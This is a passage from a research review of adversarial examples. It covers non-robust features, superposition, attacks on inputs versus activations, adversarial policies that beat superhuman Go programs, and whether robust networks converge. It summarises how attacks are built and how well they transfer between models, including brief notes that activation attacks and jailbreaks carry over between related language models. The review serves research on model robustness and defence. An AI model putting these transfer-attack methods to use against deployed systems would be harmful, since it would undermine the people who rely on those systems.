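$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a feature has a correlation with the label of 0.3, and a change within the budget can shift its value by 1 in either direction. In the worst case the correlation becomes $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, and the feature points to the wrong class.

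One such feature predicts the label only weakly, but a hundred of them with independent errors would together classify about 99.9% of ordinary images correctly. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it encourages a network to use them. An attacker who can shift them all at once then reverses the network's answer. Real images vary along these non-robust features, and the variation helps predict the label. This differs from the linear example with off-data directions, where real images contained no information about the direction that made a model fragile.

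Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. For the first, they recorded an adversarially trained network's activations for each training image, just before the final classification. They then adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations. The new image had the features that the robust network used, while any other features came from the unrelated image and had no connection with the original image's label.

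A new network trained on these images in the standard way was accurate on ordinary test images and somewhat robust. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but barely robust. The same training procedure could therefore produce more or less robust networks, depending on which features the data contained.

Their second experiment used images that look mislabelled:

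1. Take a training picture, such as one of a dog, and choose a new class for it, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly so that a standard network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Put the altered picture in the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on such pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set teaches nothing useful. The new networks nevertheless classified many ordinary test images correctly, both on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet:

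| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog is relabeled "cat", a network can fit the training set by learning to label anything that looks like a dog "cat", but it would then get almost every ordinary dog wrong. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so a score of 43.7% means the network learned a good deal from the tiny alterations, even though the visible content also predicted the training labels.

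The alterations might leak a trace of visible cat into the picture, which could help explain the random-label result. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh, who found that this leak could account for only a small amount of accuracy. It can't explain the fixed-label result, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

If networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses those features in one network should also fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, when trained normally instead, were fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. The result fits this explanation, though five architectures are a small sample.

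Some adversarial examples work differently. Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer, and a network trained on them didn't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragility can have other causes.

Their account complicates the argument from convergence. Two networks may represent images similarly because both have found the patterns that predict the labels, and some of those patterns are brittle. More data of the same kind would then confirm the brittle patterns along with the others. The networks would be learning real structure, in line with the argument, but some of it would be structure that people don't use.

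### Are these features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, replied that a pattern can help with one training task without saying much about the image. A network will also learn to rely on a meaningless mark if someone adds the mark to every picture of a cat. They argued that a real feature should be useful to learners with different objectives, and compared four:

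- supervised learning, which predicts human labels and is the only objective that Ilyas and colleagues had used;
- contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same picture similar vectors;
- masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches;
- diffusion, which removes noise from pictures.

They trained networks with each objective on robust and non-robust images, built by the method of the first experiment. Then they fitted a simple linear classifier to the resulting representations and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. To make the objectives comparable, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy that the same objective reached with ordinary training images. The table shows the worst result among the four objectives:

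| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.134 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion. Non-robust features taken from networks trained with the other three objectives were no more useful outside their own objective.

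Attacks showed the same divide. Those made on one supervised network worked well on supervised networks of other designs but poorly on networks trained with other objectives, even those of the same design. Li and colleagues point out that all these objectives produce representations that work well for classifying ordinary pictures. So networks trained with different objectives can agree about ordinary pictures without sharing weaknesses.

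The reply also casts doubt on the robust training set. In one test, a standard network trained on it was only about 12% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Networks trained on it with other objectives were even less robust. Removing brittle features from the data is therefore not enough to make a network robust, which suggests that the training process also causes some of the fragility.

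Much of the dispute is about what "real" means. The reply does not overturn the result with mislabelled images, because a pattern that gives 43.7% accuracy on untouched photographs must occur in those photographs. Non-robust features are therefore real regularities, but Li and colleagues show that they are much less useful for other purposes. That matters more for natural abstractions, and it makes non-robust features poor candidates, because natural abstractions should carry information relevant to many different tasks.

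The test with other objectives may be somewhat harsh, though. In supervised learning, the labels train the network to detect the faint pattern that goes with each class. A network trained without labels has to represent whatever is in the picture, and most of the content of these pictures has nothing to do with the class. It may miss a faint pattern that it would learn from millions of natural photographs. The poor transfer of attacks is better evidence that the objective matters, because it doesn't depend on these artificial training sets.

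Hwang and colleagues also found that attacks transferred less between networks with different training methods than between networks with different starting weights. But attacks transferred even less between different architectures, whereas Li and colleagues found that the objective mattered much more than the architecture. The studies used different image collections, budgets and sets of models, and many of the training methods that Hwang and colleagues compared were still supervised. It is therefore unclear whether training method or architecture matters more in general.

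### Features packed into too few dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another explanation, based on how networks store features. It starts from the common assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

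The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $\vec f_i$, it also produces a false signal for feature $j$ of size

$$a_i \,\langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle$$

On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the false signals are small and the network can learn to ignore any below a threshold. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature. For example, a hundred features with an activation of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.05 each contribute 0.005, but together they add 0.5 to the target. The errors can also grow from layer to layer. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, except that the small effects come from stored features instead of pixels.

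Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features were present. When every feature was always present, the model gained little by storing more features than it had neurons. When features were rare, it stored more of them per neuron and became easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the model arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

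Conversely, making the toy models more robust through adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in a standard model as in a robust one. The robust models were often harder to fool than their superposition alone would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The evidence from a real network is weaker, because nobody can list its true features or directly control how tightly it packs them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of versions of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of learned features, which should be harder when there is more superposition. The activations of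 the more robust versions were easier to rebuild.

Attacked images also activated more of these learned features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the number rose from about 126 to 351 under a many-step attack, as the theory predicts, but hardly changed under a one-step attack.

Both ResNet18 results have another possible explanation. Adversarial training discourages a network from using brittle features, so it may leave the network with fewer features to store. The network would then be more robust because the brittle features were gone, and the reduction in superposition would be a side effect. Telling these explanations apart would require reducing superposition in a real network without adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they have no way to do.

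If superposition is the main cause, wider networks might seem to be the cure, since they have more room. A rough calculation shows why that may not work. Suppose $k$ features have random directions in $n$ dimensions. The squared overlap between two of them averages $1/n$, so the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about $k/n$. If the attacker's changes to the activations have a total length of $D$, the largest false signal is about

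$$D\sqrt{k/n}$$

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is about $2.2D$. Doubling the width lowers it to $1.6D$, but also doubling the number of features brings it back to $2.2D$. Adding width lowers it only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

Standard training gives little reason to expect larger models to use their extra capacity to reduce interference. A feature that slightly improves predictions on ordinary data is worth storing even if it adds interference that only an attacker would exploit. Gorton and Lewis suggest that robustness may require giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides. They didn't test networks of different widths, but any extra capacity in larger vision models hasn't made them robust under standard training.

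Superposition alone doesn't explain why attacks transfer between models. Two networks could store the same features in different arrangements, so features that interfere with each other in one might not in the other. Attacks would transfer only if the networks arranged similar features in similar ways, perhaps because the data determine which features can overlap with little interference.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

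Similarity scores ignore one difference between representations that can decide whether an attack transfers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare attacks that change the input with attacks that directly change a model's activations. Their simplest case is a model $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a representation with $H$ entries and $w$ contains the weights that turn it into a score. A rotation $Q$ gives the model a twin:

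$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The two rotations cancel, so the twin gives the same score for every input. Any attack on the input therefore harms both models equally.

An attack on the activations adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation. This changes the first model's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the twin's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For a given length, the most effective $\delta$ against the first model runs parallel to $w$. The effect on the twin, as a fraction of the effect on the first model, is then

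$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For a random rotation, the average size of the ratio is therefore small:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 1,000 entries, the attack's effect on the twin averages about 2.5% of its original size, and half the time it pushes the score in the opposite direction. Multiplying the number of entries by 100 reduces this average only to a tenth. The chance of strong transfer falls much faster. At 1,000 entries, the chance that the effect exceeds 20% of the original in either direction is below one in a hundred million.

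The twins are rotated copies of each other, so their kernels are identical and their neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1. They share every input attack but almost no activation attacks. The models in the linear example also scored 1 on both measures but did not share input attacks, so these scores alone don't show whether two models share input attacks.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They searched for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another class, altering either the pixels or the activations in a chosen layer. The pixel changes worked almost as well on networks not used in the search. The activation changes worked as well as the pixel changes on the networks used in the search but much less well on the others, although first-layer changes sometimes transferred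 slightly. Searching against several networks at once made no clear difference.

The pixel changes were larger than those in most robustness tests, which may have made them easier to transfer. The proof also doesn't explain why separately trained networks respond similarly to altered inputs, because it assumes that the twins compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

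Activation attacks did transfer between models when their representations pointed in similar directions. Language models fine-tuned from the same starting model had nearly parallel vectors for the same text, with an average cosine above 0.9, and the same attack often worked on several of them. For independently developed models, the average cosine was below 0.05, even though some pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99.

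Gupta and colleagues worry that if representations converge as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, one activation attack might eventually work on many models. That would require models to use the same directions for the same things, which is a stronger kind of convergence than anyone has established. The hypothesis concerns only relations between inputs.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that language models with higher neighbour overlap tend to share vulnerabilities, and that the pattern is clearer among larger models.

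### A shared blind spot in Go programs

In the board game Go, programs far better than people share a mistake that amateurs can avoid. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that searched enough positions per move to be stronger than the best human players.

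The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps, but even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of a sample of 50 games.

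Without any further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against either program. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also used it to beat Leela Zero. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

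The weakness is therefore much more widely shared than the adversary's results suggest. The adversary had learned to play against KataGo's replies and couldn't adjust when another program played differently, while a person could. Transfer rates for images have the same limitation, because they measure how often one particular change works on a second model. A slightly different change might exploit the same weakness more reliably, so a rate of 15% between architectures may understate how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

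KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself and, with enough search, reached the level of top human players.

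The transformer program lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary and 78% to a version trained further against the transformer. The 78% loss rate shows that a similar strategy can beat the new program, and the 2.5% rate suggests that it had the same weakness from the start. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely meet the positions that would expose its mistake, but they haven't tested this explanation.

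Training against the strategy gave KataGo only limited protection. Its developer added ring positions to the training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at a superhuman level of search. Tseng and colleagues went through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games at a moderate level of search. That adversary won only 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions, though another still won 42% at a much higher level of search.

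The new adversaries mostly used rings of a different shape or with different stones inside. A person would see these as small variations on one trick and find them no harder to defend against. The programs seem to have learned particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

Unlike the non-robust features in images, this mistake involves a concept that people also use, whether a group of stones is safe. The programs apply it well in almost every normal game but go wrong on positions that normal play rarely produces. Because they learn mainly by playing themselves, shared human data can't easily explain the shared error.

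There is some evidence that the weakness persists as a program becomes stronger. An adversary trained against the latest KataGo also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. An early adversary that could beat the earliest version didn't work well against the later two. KataGo had thus lost one weakness and developed another, which it kept for the rest of its training.

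## Does training for robustness make models more alike?

Networks of different designs tend to become more alike when developers train them to resist attacks, although the result depends on the dataset and on which parts of the networks researchers compare. There is better evidence for this effect than for the claim, made in the argument from convergence, that similarity leads to robustness.

### Why robustness might leave fewer options

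The linear example gives a simple reason to expect this. Its models score each input by $w \cdot x + v \cdot x$, and accuracy on ordinary data places no limit on the off-data weights $v$, but a robustness requirement does. Suppose that the smallest score of any real input has size $m$, and that changes shorter than $\varepsilon$ must not flip any answer. The distance to the decision boundary, $m/\|w+v\|$, must then be at least $\varepsilon$, which gives

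$$\|v\| \le \sqrt{\frac{m^2}{\varepsilon^2} - \|w\|^2}$$

With $m = 1$ and $\|w\| = 1$, the length of $v$ can be almost 10 if the budget is 0.1, but only about 0.5 if it is 0.9. Two models can therefore differ less in off-data directions when the budget is larger.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that the representations of ImageNet networks with different architectures became more similar as the networks became more robust. They concluded that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. This is a modified form of the universality hypothesis, an older conjecture that all networks trained for the same task end up highly similar.

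### Inverted images

Ordinary similarity scores can rate two networks as alike even when they rely on different features, because features often occur together. The study had to deal with this problem first. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) explains it with two imaginary networks, one with a neuron that responds to cats' tails and the other with a neuron that responds to cats' ears. Most pictures with a cat's tail also contain its ears, so both neurons respond to nearly the same pictures.

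For example, suppose half the pictures in a collection show cats, 95% of the cat pictures include the ears, and 95% (independently) include the tail. If one network has a single neuron that detects ears and another has a single neuron that detects tails, their CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons, or about 0.82. The score is high even though the networks use different features.

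Researchers can separate the two features with an inverted image, a model metamer that starts from a photograph of another class (the seed) instead of noise. For example, the search might change a picture of a toucan until the first network represents it almost the same way as a target picture of a cat. Researchers then give the changed picture to both networks and compare how they represent it.

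If the first network relies on tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. Adding ears wouldn't bring the representation closer to the target, so the search leaves them out. The ear neuron in the second network doesn't activate, and the similarity score falls. The search has to start from an unrelated picture and change it gradually, because the target itself would also match perfectly, ears included.

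At about the same time, Nanda and colleagues proposed their measure of shared invariance, which rests on the same idea. Some years earlier, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reported that images rebuilt from a robust network's representation resemble the originals, even when the originals are unlike the training data.

Nine standard ImageNet architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images. Jones reports that their similarity was much lower on inverted images. But as a network became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture increased.

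The low similarity scores for standard networks need careful interpretation, because they are partly another sign that small adversarial changes often fail to transfer between designs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows that an inverted image from a standard network still looks almost exactly like the seed. The image is therefore much like an adversarial example, since people see a toucan and the network represents a cat. With robust networks, the search adds visible parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish.

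### Other measures and other datasets

Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the result depended on CKA or on ImageNet. They used four measures. Two of them, CKA and a score based on Procrustes distance, compare whole representations. The third is a stricter form of neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across both lists, so {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} score 2/4 instead of 2/3. The fourth, representation topology divergence, compares the overall shape of the two sets of points, such as how they cluster.

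The networks had adversarial training budgets of 0 (standard training), 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. Each budget limits the total length of the change to an image, not the change to each colour value. A change of length 3 spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture moves each colour value by about 2/255. Every comparison paired two designs with the same training data and budget, and used the layer just before the final classification.

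| | ImageNet | ImageNet100 (100 classes) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Largest budget | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Similarity on ordinary images | Rose with robustness on all four measures | Significant relation only for neighbours | Significant relation only for neighbours |
| Similarity on inverted images | Rose | Rose | Rose |

The dataset affected the results more than the measure did. On ordinary images, the ImageNet100 networks were quite similar in absolute terms, while the CIFAR-10 networks were not. At the largest budget, the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on clean images ranged from 57% to 86%, so some of their dissimilarity may come from networks that hadn't learned the task well. The four ImageNet100 designs give only six pairs at each budget, which makes a trend hard to detect.

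Inverted images gave a more consistent result, which suggests that robust networks increasingly rely on the same features of a picture. However, all the robust networks had nearly the same kind of adversarial training, so the experiments can't show whether networks made robust in other ways would also be more alike.

Greater competence doesn't explain the similarity either. A standard ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 62.8% for the version trained with the largest budget. The robust networks were more alike despite being less accurate, whereas Huh and colleagues had found that similarity increased with competence. Robust networks may resemble each other partly because they ignore the same information.

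### Similar representations but different predictions

Robust networks do not always give the same answers, so they are not interchangeable. Klabunde and colleagues measured how often two networks chose the same class for a picture, whether or not it was correct. On ordinary pictures, this agreement fell as robustness rose. On inverted images, it rose with robustness, but the networks still differed noticeably.

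Lower accuracy probably explains part of the fall. Two networks that are each right about 76% of the time must both be right, and so agree, on at least 52% of pictures. At 63% accuracy, the minimum is only 26%. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement rose relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allowed, but they considered the lower end of that range unrealistic. The upper end didn't explain the fall, since the robust networks could have agreed much more than they did.

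When the most robust ImageNet networks disagreed, it was not mainly about the pictures they represented differently. On three of the four measures, two networks had slightly more similar representations of the pictures they classified differently than of those they classified alike. On the neighbour measure, their representations of the pictures they classified differently were less similar, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

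That left the final layer, which turns the representation into a score for each class. Suppose two networks represent a picture by the same two numbers, 1 and 0.9. The first network subtracts the second number from the first and labels the picture "dog" if the result is positive and "wolf" if it is negative. It gets $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so its label is "dog". The second network does the same but first multiplies the numbers by 0.9 and 1.1, so it gets $0.9 - 0.99 = -0.09$ and its label is "wolf". If the numbers were 1 and 0.2, both labels would be "dog". Networks with identical representations can therefore label borderline pictures differently. Robust networks probably have many borderline pictures, because they tend to be less confident.

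A similarity score can also miss differences that matter for accuracy. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, cite a finding by Ding and colleagues that CKA changes little when researchers delete parts of a representation closely tied to accuracy.

To test the explanation, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on ordinary images, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The new classifiers agreed with each other more than the original robust networks did, and even more than standard networks did, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. The new layers were less accurate and less robust than the old ones, so better accuracy can't explain the higher agreement.

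Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original final layers had too little time to become similar. Early layers usually settle first, so the final layer receives a stable representation only late in training. Another possible reason is that training one linear layer on a fixed representation is a convex problem, with no separate local minima where training could get stuck. Similar representations should then lead to similar classifiers, which is not guaranteed when training a whole network.

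### Can one network use another's representation?

Lenc and Vedaldi used a more practical test of similarity, joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) applied it to CIFAR-10 networks in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, training only a linear connection between the two halves.

When the connection was trained for ordinary accuracy, every combination worked, including robust networks joined to standard ones. But robust accuracy often dropped sharply, even when both parts came from the same robust network. The simple connection was enough to trade robustness for accuracy, so the drop doesn't prove that two networks are incompatible.

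They then trained the connection on attacked images. Two robust networks could now be joined at any layer and keep both kinds of accuracy. Joining a robust network to a standard one mostly did not preserve both, except when the robust network came first and the join was close to the output. Consistent with this, Cianfarani and colleagues found low similarity scores (CKA) between robust and standard networks with otherwise identical set-ups.

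Balogh and Jelasity think joins near the output are easy because the representations there have already separated into classes. Even networks trained for different tasks could be joined at that stage. Jones and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues both compared networks just before the final classification, so some of the similarity they found may reflect the shared labels. But standard networks have the same labels too, so shared labels alone can't explain why similarity rises with robustness.

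There is less evidence about networks that learn without labels. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) reports that adversarial training brings contrastive and supervised learners towards a universal set of representations. Its main evidence is that each robust network represents clean and attacked images similarly. Two networks could both be stable in this way and still differ from each other.

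### What robust networks share with standard ones

The overlap between robust and standard networks is asymmetric. Nanda and colleagues compared an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a standard one by making metamers for each. The standard network agreed with the robust network's labels for 56% of the robust network's metamers. The robust network agreed with the standard network's labels for only 14% of the standard network's metamers, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap on ImageNet.

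The asymmetry can be explained by non-robust features, which a standard network uses and a robust one mostly doesn't. A metamer for the robust network must contain features that the standard network also responds to. The standard network's metamers can consist largely of non-robust features that the robust network doesn't respond to.

The amount of adversarial training makes a difference, however. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, altered 990 pictures so that a ResNet-50 represented them like each of ten unrelated target pictures. They then measured how similar other networks found each altered picture and its target. If the other network uses the same features, it should also represent the two alike. The table shows the average cosine similarity, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction:

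| Other network | Standard ResNet-50 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNetB4 (convolutional) | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because some networks may give fairly similar vectors even to unrelated pictures. Within each row, the similarity was highest for a slightly robust ResNet-50 and fell as the budget grew further. All twelve networks that Springer and colleagues tested, including transformers and CLIP, showed this pattern.

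Slightly robust networks thus share features with every standard network tested, even though standard networks share few features with each other. A little adversarial training may remove mainly the features specific to one network. Springer and colleagues suggest that heavier adversarial training makes a network ignore many brittle features that standard networks rely on, so the overlap shrinks again. They used only one network design to create the altered pictures, so the best perturbation budget may differ for other designs.

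The result also limits what we can infer about similarity from the transfer of attacks. An attack on one standard network sometimes causes another to make the same error, but usually without making its whole representation resemble the target's. Sharing a few vulnerable features may be enough for an attack to transfer.

The pattern was different for networks with strong adversarial training. Attacks built on a standard ResNet-50 didn't transfer to them, but attacks transferred increasingly well as Springer and colleagues made the ResNet-50 more robust. Robust networks therefore seem to share weaknesses that attacks built on standard networks don't exploit.

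### The weaknesses that remain

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examines these common weaknesses directly. It compares two convolutional and two transformer designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For every colour value in a picture, the study records whether a small increase would raise the network's loss, lower it or barely change it. It then compares the resulting maps between networks.

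The similarity between two networks' sensitivity maps was consistently positive when both networks were robust, even if their designs differed, but close to zero when at least one was a standard network. Standard networks had noisy maps, while robust ones were mostly sensitive in the parts of the picture that contained the object. If adversarial training removes sensitivity elsewhere, the sensitivity that remains is more likely to be in the same places across networks.

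The study then tested whether attacks transferred, with several controls. Large changes can damage a picture so badly that any network would struggle with it, so the main tests used a small budget of 4/255. They included only pictures that every network had classified correctly before the attack. To separate the effect of training from that of architecture, the study also attacked standard and robust versions of the same design. These are the success rates for ResNet-50:

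| Attack built on | Same network | Three other designs, same type of training | ResNet-50 with the other type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

A shared architecture wasn't enough for attacks to transfer. Across all pairs of robust networks, transferred attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. Robust networks also resist direct attacks, which succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. On average, the success rate of a transferred attack was about 18% of the rate for a direct attack on the same target. For attacks from the standard ResNet-50 on other standard networks, which have almost no resistance to direct attacks, the figure was about 3%.

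The contrast between robust and standard networks depends on this adjustment. In absolute terms, attacks on the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard one slightly more often than they fooled other robust networks. Some transfer between robust networks may also come from difficult pictures that all of them only just classify correctly. The sensitivity maps are better evidence of a shared weakness because they compare directions of change, not just errors.

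A similar pattern appeared in the study's tests of a language model that answered questions about pictures, where only the network that processed the images varied. Attacks designed for the standard image network succeeded against robust ones at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks designed for one robust network succeeded 6% to 12% of the time against a different robust network, compared with 13% to 14% for attacks designed for the network being tested. The robust networks all had the same architecture, which may have made transfer easier, but the standard network had that architecture too, and attacks on it rarely transferred.

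Shared weaknesses matter if someone uses several robust networks as backups for each other, because a change that fools one is more likely to fool the rest than if their errors were independent. The danger is still limited for classifiers, since an attack on the robust ResNet-50 fooled each of the other three only 1.4% to 8.4% of the time.

The risk was much greater for purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. An attack designed against one purifier succeeded 80% of the time, on average, against eight others and the classifier alone. All of these systems used the same classifier, which probably helped the attacks transfer. But attacks designed against weak purifiers rarely worked on the strongest ones, so the shared classifier can't fully explain the transfer.

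Like adversarial training, overlap in training data or tasks can lead models to share weaknesses. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that models become more similar as this overlap increases, and that attacks transfer more easily between more similar vision models.

The robust networks became hard to fool because their developers trained them against attacks. This training ruled out many of the solutions that standard training allows, which left the networks with more features in common. Their similarity therefore resulted from the training and doesn't show that convergence makes networks robust. The remaining solutions still contain errors, and an attacker who finds one has a better chance of using it against several networks.

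## Are models with more similar or more human-like representations harder to fool?

Adversarial training makes networks more alike, but the argument from convergence depends on the converse, that models that are more alike should be harder to fool even without adversarial training. The most direct tests of this idea compare models with people or monkeys instead of with each other.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also covers people, so models that converge on natural abstractions should develop more human-like representations. Closeness to human vision is therefore a second measure of convergence. López-Cardona and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that if models approach a representation that brains share, larger models should match brain activity better.

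### Do better vision models see more like primates?

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared image classifiers with two macaque monkeys. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a network's representation that best separates the two and measured how far along that direction each picture fell. They did the same with recordings from about 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two higher visual areas. The similarity score is high if the cars that fall closest to the planes in the network's representation also do so in the monkey's.

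| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets and the monkeys | 0.24 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks and each other | 0.69 |

The robust networks agreed closely with each other but were no closer to the monkeys than standard networks were. Among the 43 standard networks, the more accurate ones tended to match the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). Both results count against the idea that networks and primates are approaching the same representation, although two monkeys and 200 neurons are a small sample.

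Whether vision models become more human-like as they grow depends on what researchers compare. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that a larger model doesn't necessarily match the brain better. But Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that deeper versions of one common design came closer to people's judgments of which pictures are similar. The 2026 paper also reports that a short period of adversarial training improved one network's match with brain recordings, most of all for early visual areas.

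### Likeness to people and resistance to attack

Even if scaling doesn't reliably make models more human-like, the most human-like models might still be the hardest to fool. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this with 491 vision models and over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 participants. They measured accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that most ImageNet models get wrong. By one of their measures of human likeness, the five most human-like models classified 60% of these photographs correctly, compared with 31% for the five least human-like models and 10% for five models of average likeness.

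Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that more human-like models still tended to be more accurate on these photographs after controlling for accuracy on ordinary ones. But the middle group in human-likeness did worst, so making a model somewhat more human-like doesn't necessarily improve its accuracy. More importantly, nobody altered the photographs to fool a particular model, so the test doesn't show how well the models would withstand deliberate attacks.

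Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2026), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used deliberate attacks. They took 144 image classifiers from Brain-Score, a public library that scores models on their likeness to primate vision, and used 105 of its benchmarks. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with brain recordings. Behavioural ones compare its answers and errors with people's, and engineering ones measure accuracy on tasks such as recognizing distorted pictures. Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each group and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy a straight-line fit to each average accounts for:

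| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
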